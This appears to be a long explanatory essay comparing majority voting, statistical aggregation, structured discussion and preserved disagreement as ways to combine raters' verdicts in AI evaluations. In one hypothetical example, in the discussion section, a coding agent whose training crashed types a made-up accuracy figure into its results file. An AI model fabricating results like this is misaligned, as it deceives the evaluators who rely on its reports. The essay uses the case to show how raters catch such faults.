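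3. Treat those estimates as correct and use Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability that each requirement is met.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose that half of the requirements are met. According to step 2, rater A is strict and accepts 60% of met requirements and 5% of unmet ones. Raters B and C are lenient, and each accepts 95% of met requirements and 70% of unmet ones. A rejects a requirement that B and C accept. If it is met, the chance of these votes is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.361. If it is unmet, the chance is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.466. The probability that it is met is therefore 0.361 / (0.361 + 0.466), or about 44%, so the method labels it unmet, against the majority vote. Acceptance by B and C is weak evidence because they also accept most unmet requirements.

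The method can recover the error rates only if they are identifiable, which means that enough data would single out one set of values. Two raters aren't enough. Their votes can form four patterns, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers because they must add up to 100%. But there are five unknowns: the share of met requirements and each rater's acceptance rates for met and unmet requirements. Three raters produce eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Each rater must also accept met and unmet requirements at different rates, and the sample must contain both kinds.

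Even then, the data fit equally well if every "met" becomes "unmet" and each rater's acceptance rates for the two are swapped. The organiser has to assume that the raters are mostly right to rule this out. The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If two raters share a misconception, the method may overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and give them more weight. The organiser can't detect this with three raters, because estimating the unknowns uses all seven numbers. Adding a fourth rater would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six to check the independence assumption.

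Simple voting may still be the better choice in practice. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven language models sort texts into categories and took the most common answer. They preferred this to Dawid-Skene partly because earlier studies had found that simple voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters, where a more complex model can fit noise. The vote came very close to human labels when the models sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 types, but the models had more difficulty judging why one scientific paper cited another. Estimating each rater's error rates seems most useful when raters differ a lot and each has judged many items.

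### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Critics of majority voting point out that it can produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose a task passes only if both of its requirements are met, and three raters judge it:

| | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | met | met | pass |
| Rater B | met | not met | fail |
| Rater C | not met | met | fail |
| Majority | met | met | fail |

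Each requirement gets two votes out of three, so an organiser who counts requirement by requirement will pass the task, even though two of the three raters think it failed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars know a version of it as the doctrinal paradox, which the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon was the first to study experimentally. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Collective Decision-Making*, a group's voting method can matter more than what its members think.

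A defender of voting can reply that this is a reason to choose the question carefully and fix it in advance. If the aim is to be right, the two ways of counting can be compared on accuracy. Suppose that three raters are each right 80% of the time on each of two requirements, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then right on each requirement 89.6% of the time. When both requirements are met, counting by requirement correctly passes the task 80.3% of the time (0.896²). Voting on the whole task does so only 70.5% of the time, because each rater must judge both requirements correctly to vote for a pass. When just one requirement is met, counting by requirement wrongly passes the task 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a vote on the whole task.

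Voting on each requirement is therefore better at recognising good work, while voting on the whole task is slightly better at rejecting bad work. The difference grows with the number of requirements. With seven, as in DevAI's speech-emotion task, voting on each requirement would recognise a perfect solution 46% of the time, and voting on the whole task only 11%. Neither rate is good enough, so raters must be very accurate before anyone can trust a verdict that depends on a long checklist.

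The dilemma also matters less if the published score is a share of requirements met, like DevAI's main figures, because it affects only the count of completed tasks. The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem by asking each rater for one overall judgement, but then doesn't record which parts failed.

### Flaws that only one rater notices

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the majority verdict is wrong when one rater spots a real fault and two miss it. The organiser may then discard the only useful observation.

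*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining a panel's findings, using AI models instead of people. The models looked for faulty steps in 200 written solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which human annotators had already marked about 780 errors. Majority voting kept a step only if more than half of the panel had flagged it, while pooling kept every step that any model had flagged. In the third method, discussion, the models argued over their findings under a moderator, another model that could not see the problem or the solution.

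Each score below is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the share of faulty steps a panel caught and the share of sound steps it did not flag. "Open" models have weights that anyone can download.

| Panel | Majority vote | Pooling | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
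| Five small or medium open models | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Three runs of Qwen3.6-27B | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

Voting came last every time. When a majority flagged a step as faulty, it was right 86% to 93% of the time, but it found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps. Among the five small and medium models, the vote scored 54.9, while the best single model scored 65.4.

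Condorcet's theorem explains much of this result. The five small and medium models each found between 34.5% and 50.3% of the faulty steps when working alone, so nearly all of them were more likely to miss a faulty step than find it. A majority vote among such judges tends to do worse than the judges do individually. The models' majority vote found 38.2% of the faulty steps, slightly below their individual average of 40.6%.

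Because this benchmark has an answer key, it also shows the correlated errors that DevAI could not. If those five models had missed steps independently, all five would have missed about 7% of the faulty steps. Pooling caught 78.5% of them, so all five missed 21.5%, about three times as many, because some errors were hard for every model to detect.

Most of the benefit came from pooling, which requires no discussion. Discussion did better than pooling for four of the six panels, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and worse for the other two. On a second benchmark, the two were nearly level at 61.5 and 61.7, while voting scored 54.0. Discussion also required more model calls, raising the total for the three runs of gpt-oss-120b from 600 for the independent judgements to 2,173. Wang, Singh and colleagues note that discussion also removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, which their scores don't measure.

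These results don't transfer directly to a panel of people marking requirements. The models were searching freely through long solutions, and if a model didn't mention a step, the count treated that as a vote that the step was sound. A human rater who must mark each requirement as met or not met has at least considered it. Pooling would also be a poor rule for final verdicts. If one objection were enough to reject a requirement, three independent raters with 80% accuracy would accept only 51.2% of the requirements that were met.

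A defender of voting could combine the two by pooling everything the raters notice and then having each rater vote separately on every item. The lone rater's error message would reach the others without a debate in which the most confident person might prevail. The *Reasoning Jury* comparison did not include this second vote, so the design is promising but unproven.

Letting the lone rater argue the point in person is riskier. Grofman and colleagues report that, in a model of juries, majority verdicts produce fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than unanimous ones. This result assumes that a minority is no more persuasive when it is right than an equally large minority is when it is wrong. If dissenters are more persuasive when they are right, that advantage must be large enough to offset how often they are wrong. When three independent raters with 80% accuracy split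 two to one, the majority is right four times as often as the dissenter. Discussion therefore improves on their vote only if dissenters win more than four times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. For raters with 90% accuracy, they would have to win more than nine times as often.

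## The case for discussion until raters agree

Supporters of consensus expect dissenters to win far more often when they are right than when they are wrong, because a rater who is right can often show the others why. Discussion lets the other raters ask for the reasons behind an objection and check them, whereas a vote counts well-supported and careless objections equally.

### What raters can correct by talking

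Sometimes one rater has seen evidence that the others missed. Suppose a coding agent had to train a model and save its accuracy to a file. Two raters find the file, see an accuracy of 91%, and mark the requirement as met. The third has read the log and knows that the training crashed and the agent then typed the figure into the file. A majority vote would pass this work, but if the third rater shows the other two the log, they will probably change their minds.

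Raters also misread tasks. If a user asks a phone agent to draft an email, two raters might fail the run because the agent never sent it. In discussion, the third rater only has to point to the word "draft" to correct them. A larger panel might not help, since other raters who skim the instruction could make the same mistake.

Other disputes come from unclear criteria. DevAI's speech-emotion task required the agent to remove noise from the recordings. Raters might disagree about whether a program that only cuts out the silent stretches meets this requirement, and examining the program for longer won't settle the question. They have to agree on an interpretation, write it down, apply it to every agent and regrade any work they judged differently before. The organiser could have defined "noise" in the instructions, but few organisers can foresee every doubtful case. Agreeing on a definition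 makes the grading consistent, though it may not be the definition the task's author intended.

Finally, some raters can draw the wrong conclusion from evidence that all of them have seen. Suppose an agent's model scores 99% on its test recordings, and two raters are impressed. The third points out that the program copied every recording several times before dividing them into training and test sets, so most of the test recordings were also in the training set. All three raters had read the code, but only one had recognized the problem. Pooling written notes would share this objection with the other two, but they might need to ask questions before they understood it.

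Psychologists say that "truth wins" when one group member with the right answer can convert a mistaken majority. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarises the conditions for this. The members must share enough concepts for someone to demonstrate that an answer is right or wrong, and the strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence, predicts whether the majority will change its mind. It is much easier to demonstrate that a program crashed than that an advertisement looks unprofessional.

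Discussion can make a panel considerably more accurate than a majority vote. Suppose three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, and a lone dissenter persuades the other two 90% of the time when right and 10% of the time when wrong. The panel would be right 94.4% of the time after discussion, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote. A majority vote would need five such raters to be about as accurate.

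Discussion could help even more when raters make correlated errors. In the earlier example with misleading evidence, the same rates of persuasion would raise the accuracy of three raters from 81.5% to about 88%, mainly because a single rater who wasn't misled could convince the other two. This estimate is optimistic because misleading evidence also makes a wrong majority harder to persuade. And on about half of the misleading requirements, all three raters are wrong, so none of them would argue for the correct answer.

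### Four ways to organise the discussion

In an open discussion like the one among the DevAI experts, raters who have already judged alone go through their reasons and evidence together until they all accept the same answer. Requiring unanimity protects a lone rater with a good objection, because the others can't outvote that person. But it also pressures the last holdout, who may give in because the meeting has gone on too long or a colleague is more senior.

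The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, reduces this pressure by hiding who said what. An organiser circulates everyone's judgements and reasons without names, and the participants revise their answers privately. This repeats until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds has passed. A junior rater can contradict a senior one without embarrassment. However, written rounds are slow, and it is harder to question someone closely through an intermediary.

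The IDEA protocol takes the anonymous estimates from Delphi and adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each participant studies the question alone and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
2. Discuss: the group sees all the estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons and evidence behind them.
3. Estimate: each participant privately gives a second estimate.
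4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

Participants in IDEA never have to agree, so it is a vote held after a discussion. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that this is meant to control groupthink. The experts in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in their field, and they sought a shared understanding of terms but no consensus on the scores. Raters of agents could likewise agree on what counts as removing noise and then mark each program privately.

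In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Five groups of five people judged 25 findings whose replication results already existed. They spent about 15 minutes working alone on each finding and another 15 discussing it. The facilitators didn't know the results and asked anyone confident of knowing one to stay out of that discussion. The participants classified 84% of the findings correctly, but this figure alone doesn't measure how much the discussion contributed.

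*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef, and their predictions were later scored against the actual measurements. Feedback and discussion cleared up ambiguous wording, and participants' second estimates were better than their first, both individually and as groups. The participants did all of this remotely, which suggests that a grading panel wouldn't need to meet in person.

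Adjudication saves time because the panel discusses only the items on which its first verdicts differ. Having a senior expert settle them is even quicker, but it makes the result depend on one person.

Skipping the unanimous items is safe only if raters seldom make the same mistake. Three independent raters with 80% accuracy would agree on 52% of requirements, and 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong. In the example with misleading evidence, they would agree on 79% of requirements, and about 13% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong. An organiser can guard against shared mistakes with little extra work by mixing a random sample of unanimous items in with the disputed ones, ideally without telling the panel which are which.

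### Groups and the Wason selection task

Psychologists have often tested group reasoning with a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Many people choose A and 4, the two kinds of card that the rule mentions. The right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels have even numbers. The puzzle suits research on discussion because most people get it wrong alone, but anyone who understands the answer can explain it in a few sentences.

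*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists three earlier comparisons of individual and group reasoning. People working alone were right 9%, 9% and 20% of the time, and groups 70%, 50% and 63%. In the first comparison, the researchers attributed the difference to reasoning together rather than to imitation or pressure.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collected 500 such discussions, nearly all among paid workers recruited online. Each participant first answered alone. The group, usually about three people, then talked in a text chat for a suggested five to seven minutes, and everyone answered again. The payment was $2, plus a $1 bonus for a correct answer.

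The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the members' average score improved in 64% of groups. In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so no method of counting the first answers could have found it.

Two-thirds of the final answers were still wrong, though, and some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Karadzhov and colleagues discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active participants. The results therefore describe groups that did discuss the problem, and an organiser whose raters barely take part should expect less improvement. In a pilot with 53 volunteers from a psychology department, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 57%.

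Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tried to separate the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking time. At a science festival in 11 French towns, they gave each group of roughly 20 to 200 people one problem. The participants thought in silence for five minutes, recording their answer every minute, and then talked with their neighbours. In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

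The answer is yes, although most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried John, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. The share of participants with the right answer rose from 12% after thinking in silence to 84% after discussion. On a second problem, about the price of a candy and a baguette, it rose from 41% to 91%. Across both problems, a majority was right in 2 of the 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards. Performance also improved faster during the discussion than during the silent phase.

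Voting fails when most of the panel is wrong, but a correct minority of 12% was enough to move these crowds to the right answer. Discussion made less difference when nobody could prove an answer. When groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, all six averages moved closer to the truth. When they estimated the number of goals at a World Cup, individuals became more accurate, but the average improved in two groups and got worse in two.

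### What counts as a consensus

An organiser who wants a consensus also has to decide when the panel has reached one. Shao rescored 100 of the DeliData groups in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (September 2026) and found that between 24% and 57% had reached full consensus, depending on the definition.

| What counts as full consensus | Groups counted | Share in consensus |
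|---|---|---|
| All members' last recorded choices match, including members who never wrote a message | 100 | 24.0% |
| The same, but only for groups in which everyone wrote something | 45 | 51.1% |
| All the final answers that members actually submitted match | 98 | 52.0% |
| The choices of members who wrote at least one message match | 100 | 57.0% |

About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything. The strictest count used their last recorded choice, which they may have made before the discussion began, while the most generous count left them out. Neither approach is obviously right, because a silent rater may agree, disagree or have stopped paying attention. A grading panel should therefore ask each member to confirm the final verdict, preferably in private.

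Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy in these groups. By the strictest count, 11 groups agreed on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. DeliData's evidence of improvement depends on the scoring too. Shao found that 41% of the 100 groups improved when only fully correct answers counted, and 77% under a different system of partial credit. The improvement is real on either measure, but an organiser can't expect the original paper's 64% to carry over to yes-or-no verdicts.

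### Several small groups in a large crowd

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested discussion on 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked the audience eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. At the end, everyone answered all eight again alone.

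The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete answer sheets, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' consensus answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. When people answered questions a second time without anyone having discussed them, the error of the averages fell by less than 3%, so the second try did not explain the improvement.

Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had simply applied a rule to their first estimates, such as taking the middle one or following the most confident member. They simulated seven such rules, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those any of the rules produced. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students rated how much various procedures had contributed to their consensus. Sharing arguments and reasoning together scored 7.7 out of 10, while averaging their estimates scored about 4.

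However, a single group did not do measurably better than the average of its five members' first estimates, and neither did two groups together; the advantage appeared with three. Discussion made the answers less biased on average, but it also pushed groups in different directions, and averaging several groups cancelled out much of that variation. This is a problem for the usual grading panel, which is a single group. The DevAI experts, for example, had no second group whose errors might offset their own.

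An organiser with nine raters could divide them into three panels, have each panel reach a consensus, and take the majority of the three results. The organiser could then also see how often separate discussions lead to the same verdict. But dividing the raters can make the result less accurate. If the raters are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a simple vote among all nine is right 98.0% of the time, while the majority of three panels that each voted without discussion would be right 97.0% of the time. To match the simple vote, discussion would have to raise each panel's accuracy from 89.6% to about 91.7%. That seems achievable when raters can demonstrate that their answers are correct, and discussion would help more if the raters shared misconceptions that it could expose.

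The final private estimates were more accurate on average than the groups' consensus answers, although this varied by question. Five people drawn from five different groups, each answering alone after the discussion, did better on average than everyone's first estimates combined. These results favour the IDEA protocol over a forced consensus, because people can use what they learned from the discussion without having to accept everything the group decided.

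*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites several replications of the result with people and extends it to AI models. Three small models from different companies estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, discussed the question until they agreed, and then answered again separately. Their consensus answers were more accurate than the averages of their first estimates. Discussion also helped more than just seeing one another's estimates. But it didn't help groups made up of copies of a single model, which suggests that a panel of AI judges needs members that make different mistakes.

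### Retina specialists and photographs of the eye

Grading medical images is closer to a rater's work than answering general-knowledge questions is. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, and doctors grade it from photographs on five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of producing the reference standard for an algorithm that does this grading.

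Three retina specialists graded a set of photographs independently, then reviewed every photograph on which they disagreed at all until they reached a consensus. They did this partly in their own time and partly in live sessions. The comparison covers the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

The discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6.2%, and in 97 of these the new grade was more severe. The effect was greatest for moderate or worse disease, which the final consensus found in 210 photographs. Each specialist alone had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote identified 88.1%. The vote missed 25 cases that the consensus included and flagged only 10 photographs that the consensus did not.

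Three ophthalmologists who had not taken part in the discussion graded the same photographs. By majority vote, they identified 83.8% of the 210 cases. On the full five-level scale, their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed these and assigned a likely reason for each difference.

| Likely reason for the difference | Photographs |
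|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 |
| Artefact, such as a dust spot, or a real sign of disease | 39 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 |
| How far the damage extended | 26 |
| Whether a haemorrhage was present | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

The largest group of errors is oversights, which a colleague can correct by pointing out what was missed. Artefacts are a better argument for discussion, because a speck of dust on a lens appears in the same place in many photographs. Once one specialist had recognised it, the panel could correct a whole series of mistakes, whereas additional voters might have kept mistaking the dust for disease.

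During the discussion, the specialists also found that they had been following different rules. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol's limit was one. They reassessed every photograph that might be affected. The official definitions of the five grades were also unclear in some cases, such as when numerous haemorrhages could indicate either moderate or severe disease. Many of the disagreements disappeared once the three agreed on more precise definitions.

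Krause and colleagues conclude that the consensus is the more rigorous standard. As in DevAI, though, the specialists were scored against a standard they had set themselves. The team had no separate test, such as a detailed scan of each retina, to show who was right about the 25 extra cases.

The algorithm's results offer some indirect evidence for discussion. In a low-resolution image, a microaneurysm may take up a single pixel or less. When the team gave the algorithm sharper images, its score for matching the consensus on which eyes had any disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its match with the majority vote improved by less than 1%. This suggests that the specialists' consensus reflected real details that only the sharper images showed clearly. But the team had also used consensus grades for other photographs to choose the algorithm's settings, which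 may have helped it match the consensus. For moderate or worse disease, the final algorithm scored 0.986 against both standards, so that result doesn't favour either one.

Adjudication took so much time that Krause and colleagues adjudicated only about 0.2% of the photographs they used to develop the algorithm. They trained it on ordinary grades and used the consensus grades only to choose its settings and test it, which was enough to improve its performance substantially. Evaluators of agents could save time in the same way, by voting on most items and discussing only the smaller set they use to test an AI judge.

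The specialists also said they had graded more precisely during adjudication than doctors do in everyday practice. That precision is an advantage for a medical reference standard, but less clearly so for the Remote Labor Index, where raters judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Three experts who examine a video together for half an hour may find faults that no client would notice, and could then agree to fail work that the client would have been happy to pay for.

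## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Voting and discussion both end with one verdict per item. That suits a question such as whether a file exists, but many evaluations ask whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, helpful or polite. If 11 of 20 careful raters find a reply toxic, labelling it "toxic" leaves out that nine disagreed. A discussion might persuade those nine, but many people who later read the reply without having heard the discussion may still see nothing wrong with it. Some researchers therefore treat the split as the result. They can do so without deciding whether toxicity exists apart from the people who judge it.

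### From noise to information

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the challenge to this assumption to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that raters often disagree because an item is ambiguous, not because someone made a mistake. Their CrowdTruth method looks for the source of a disagreement in the item, the rater and the set of labels. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) explains that an unclear sentence or an ambiguous labelling scheme makes raters disagree more, so a fair score for a rater has to allow for both.

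If disagreement were only noise, more ratings should reveal one clear answer. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested this in 2019 on natural language inference, in which a rater reads one sentence and decides whether it makes a second sentence true, false or neither. They had 50 crowdworkers relabel nearly 500 sentence pairs, and the disagreement persisted. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per pair. On one pair, 72 people chose "true", 25 chose "neither" and 3 chose "false". The 25 who chose "neither" may have understood the sentences in a second, reasonable way, but applying Condorcet's theorem would mean counting all 28 dissenters as mistaken. ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so such splits are less common in ordinary text.

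In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) explains that she meant plausible and meaningful differences between labels, as opposed to errors. Supporters of a related approach, perspectivism, want to preserve raters' different opinions when they train and test models, and not only on the most subjective tasks.

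### What to report instead of one label

The simplest alternative is to publish the distribution of ratings. In this invented example, 20 people rate two replies, and two AI judges each estimate the share of people who would call each reply toxic.

| | Raters who say "toxic" | Majority label | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 11 of 20 (55%) | toxic | 55% | 95% |
| Reply 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) | toxic | 95% | 55% |

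Both judges match the majority label on both replies, so both score 100% for accuracy. But judge Y has confused a borderline reply with one that nearly everyone objects to. This error shows up in total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the judge's share and the raters' share for each answer. Judge X scores 0 on both replies, while judge Y scores |0.95 − 0.55| + |0.05 − 0.45| = 0.8 on each, where 2 is the worst possible score.

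The majority label for reply 1 also depends more on who happened to be on the panel. If the 20 raters are typical, a new panel of three would label reply 1 "not toxic" about 43% of the time, and reply 2 less than 1% of the time.

Organisers can also report results by group of rater. The 11 votes against reply 1 might be split almost evenly between two countries, or they might come from all ten raters in one country and one of the ten in the other. In the second case, the reply is offensive in one country and mostly acceptable in the other, and the overall figure of 55% describes neither. The D3code dataset allows such comparisons because its 4,309 raters come from 21 countries and are balanced by age and gender. But small groups give imprecise results. With ten raters, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

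*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving partial credit. Its method works like Dawid-Skene but doesn't round the probability to a yes or no. In the earlier example, Dawid-Skene labelled a requirement unmet because it had only a 44% chance of being met. STABLEVAL would give the agent 0.44 of a point. An agent's score is then less likely to jump when one rater joins or leaves the panel. But the method still assumes that each item has a correct grade, so the 0.44 reflects uncertainty about whether the requirement was met. The 55% for reply 1 instead estimates the share of people who object to it, and would remain meaningful even if nobody were in doubt.

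Someone must eventually decide whether to delete the comment or release the model, but that decision doesn't have to be made when the raters vote. A children's site might remove anything that 20% of raters find toxic, while a political forum might wait for 80%. Both can use the same published distribution of votes. If only the majority label is published, both have to accept a threshold of 50%.

### When several answers seem right

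Even a full distribution can mislead if each rater had to choose a single answer. A rater who sees the comment "you absolute monster" on a video of a runner finishing a marathon, and doesn't know whether the commenter and runner are friends, may think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. This problem can come from missing context or from a vague definition of the property being rated. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study it in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They contrast forced choice, where a rater picks one answer, with a response set, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

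Their model links the two through a table of probabilities, the forced-choice translation matrix. For each possible response set, it gives the chance that a rater with that set will choose each answer when only one is allowed. Suppose that raters who accept both answers choose between them at random. Three quite different groups of raters would then produce the same votes:

| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced votes for "toxic" | Accept "toxic" as an answer |
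|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 5% | 35% | 60% | 35% | 65% |

A site that removes comments when at least half of raters accept "toxic" as an answer would keep the comment in the first row and remove the other two. But the site can't determine from the forced votes which row applies. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is lost unless the task specifies what raters should do when several answers fit, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe".

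This also distorts tests of AI judges. Suppose that, in the second row, people who accept both answers always vote "not toxic", while an AI judge with the same response sets votes "toxic" whenever both answers are acceptable. Then 20% of the people's forced votes would be "toxic", compared with 50% of the judge's, although their response sets are identical. A judge with different response sets could also match the human votes by accident.

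To see how much this matters, the team tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, sampling each model ten times per item. The models differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. When judging whether summaries were fluent, a model that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the team compared forced choices. When the team used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first. An organiser who relied on forced choices would have picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's.

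Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the human response sets in this comparison because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. To do so, they assumed how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and tried a range of values based on the AI judges' behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that rankings can change dramatically under plausible assumptions, but not how often they do with real raters. The models are also long out of date, so the ranking no longer matters.

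Response sets require more thought from raters, but an organiser may not need them for every item. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to estimate the translation matrix and choose judges almost as well as with complete data. When only forced choices are available, the team recommends comparing full vote distributions instead of majority labels.

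Response sets could also clarify some results from agent evaluations. Some two-to-one splits in DelegationBench may reflect firm disagreement, while in others all three students may have thought that acting and asking permission were both fine. The agent's developer would want to treat those cases differently. Pochampally left a few scenarios out of the scoring because each student gave a different answer, and these may be the ones where the right behaviour depends most on the user.

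### More items or more raters

Measuring a distribution takes more raters than finding a majority. If 55% of all potential raters would call a reply toxic, the share who say so in a sample of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 50 raters, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post from March 2026, ask how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. The full study, which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulation in which one model was better by design:

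1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, so that simulated raters split about as often as real ones.
2. For each item, draw a number of human ratings and the same number of answers from model A, which follows the same distribution as the humans.
3. Draw as many answers from model B, whose distribution contains some random noise.
4. Score both models against the human ratings, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
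5. Check whether A's lead is larger than chance would usually produce between two equally good models, using the conventional 5% threshold.

The team tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably identified the better model when B's distribution was 30% noise, along with the best number of raters per item at that budget.

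| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority label | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
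| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that organisers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten. The table supports this for total variation, but for accuracy, one or two raters worked best on four of the five datasets. Three to five raters can therefore be too few to measure a distribution but more than an organiser needs to compare models by accuracy.

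Extra raters can make an accuracy test worse. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A gives that answer 90% of the time, and model B, with 30% noise, gives it 78% of the time. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human 82% of the time and B 72%, so A's advantage is visible. With 100 human ratings and 100 answers from each model, the majority answer is almost always "toxic" for the humans and for both models. Both models then score nearly 100%, so the majority vote hides the difference the test was meant to find. The organiser has also used 100 ratings on one comment instead of collecting one rating on each of 100 comments.

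The best splits in the simulation would make strange benchmarks because they include so few items. 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover one tweet. This can work in the simulation because model B's noise affects every item. But a real model may handle ordinary insults well and fail on sarcasm or dialect, and eight comments would probably miss that. Organisers should therefore give more weight to the advice to use more than ten raters than to the exact optimum. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not collect new ratings to check the results.

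The simulation also treats each rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. On the toxic comments, this raised the number of ratings needed to compare distributions from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. For accuracy, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500. A benchmark that ignores raters' habits may therefore make a winner look more certain than it is.

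Adding raters helps less when they are all looking for the same answer. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated 2 to 18 raters labelling objects in images and found clear diminishing returns after about six to eight raters. It also found that agreement fell when groups of raters followed different labelling conventions.

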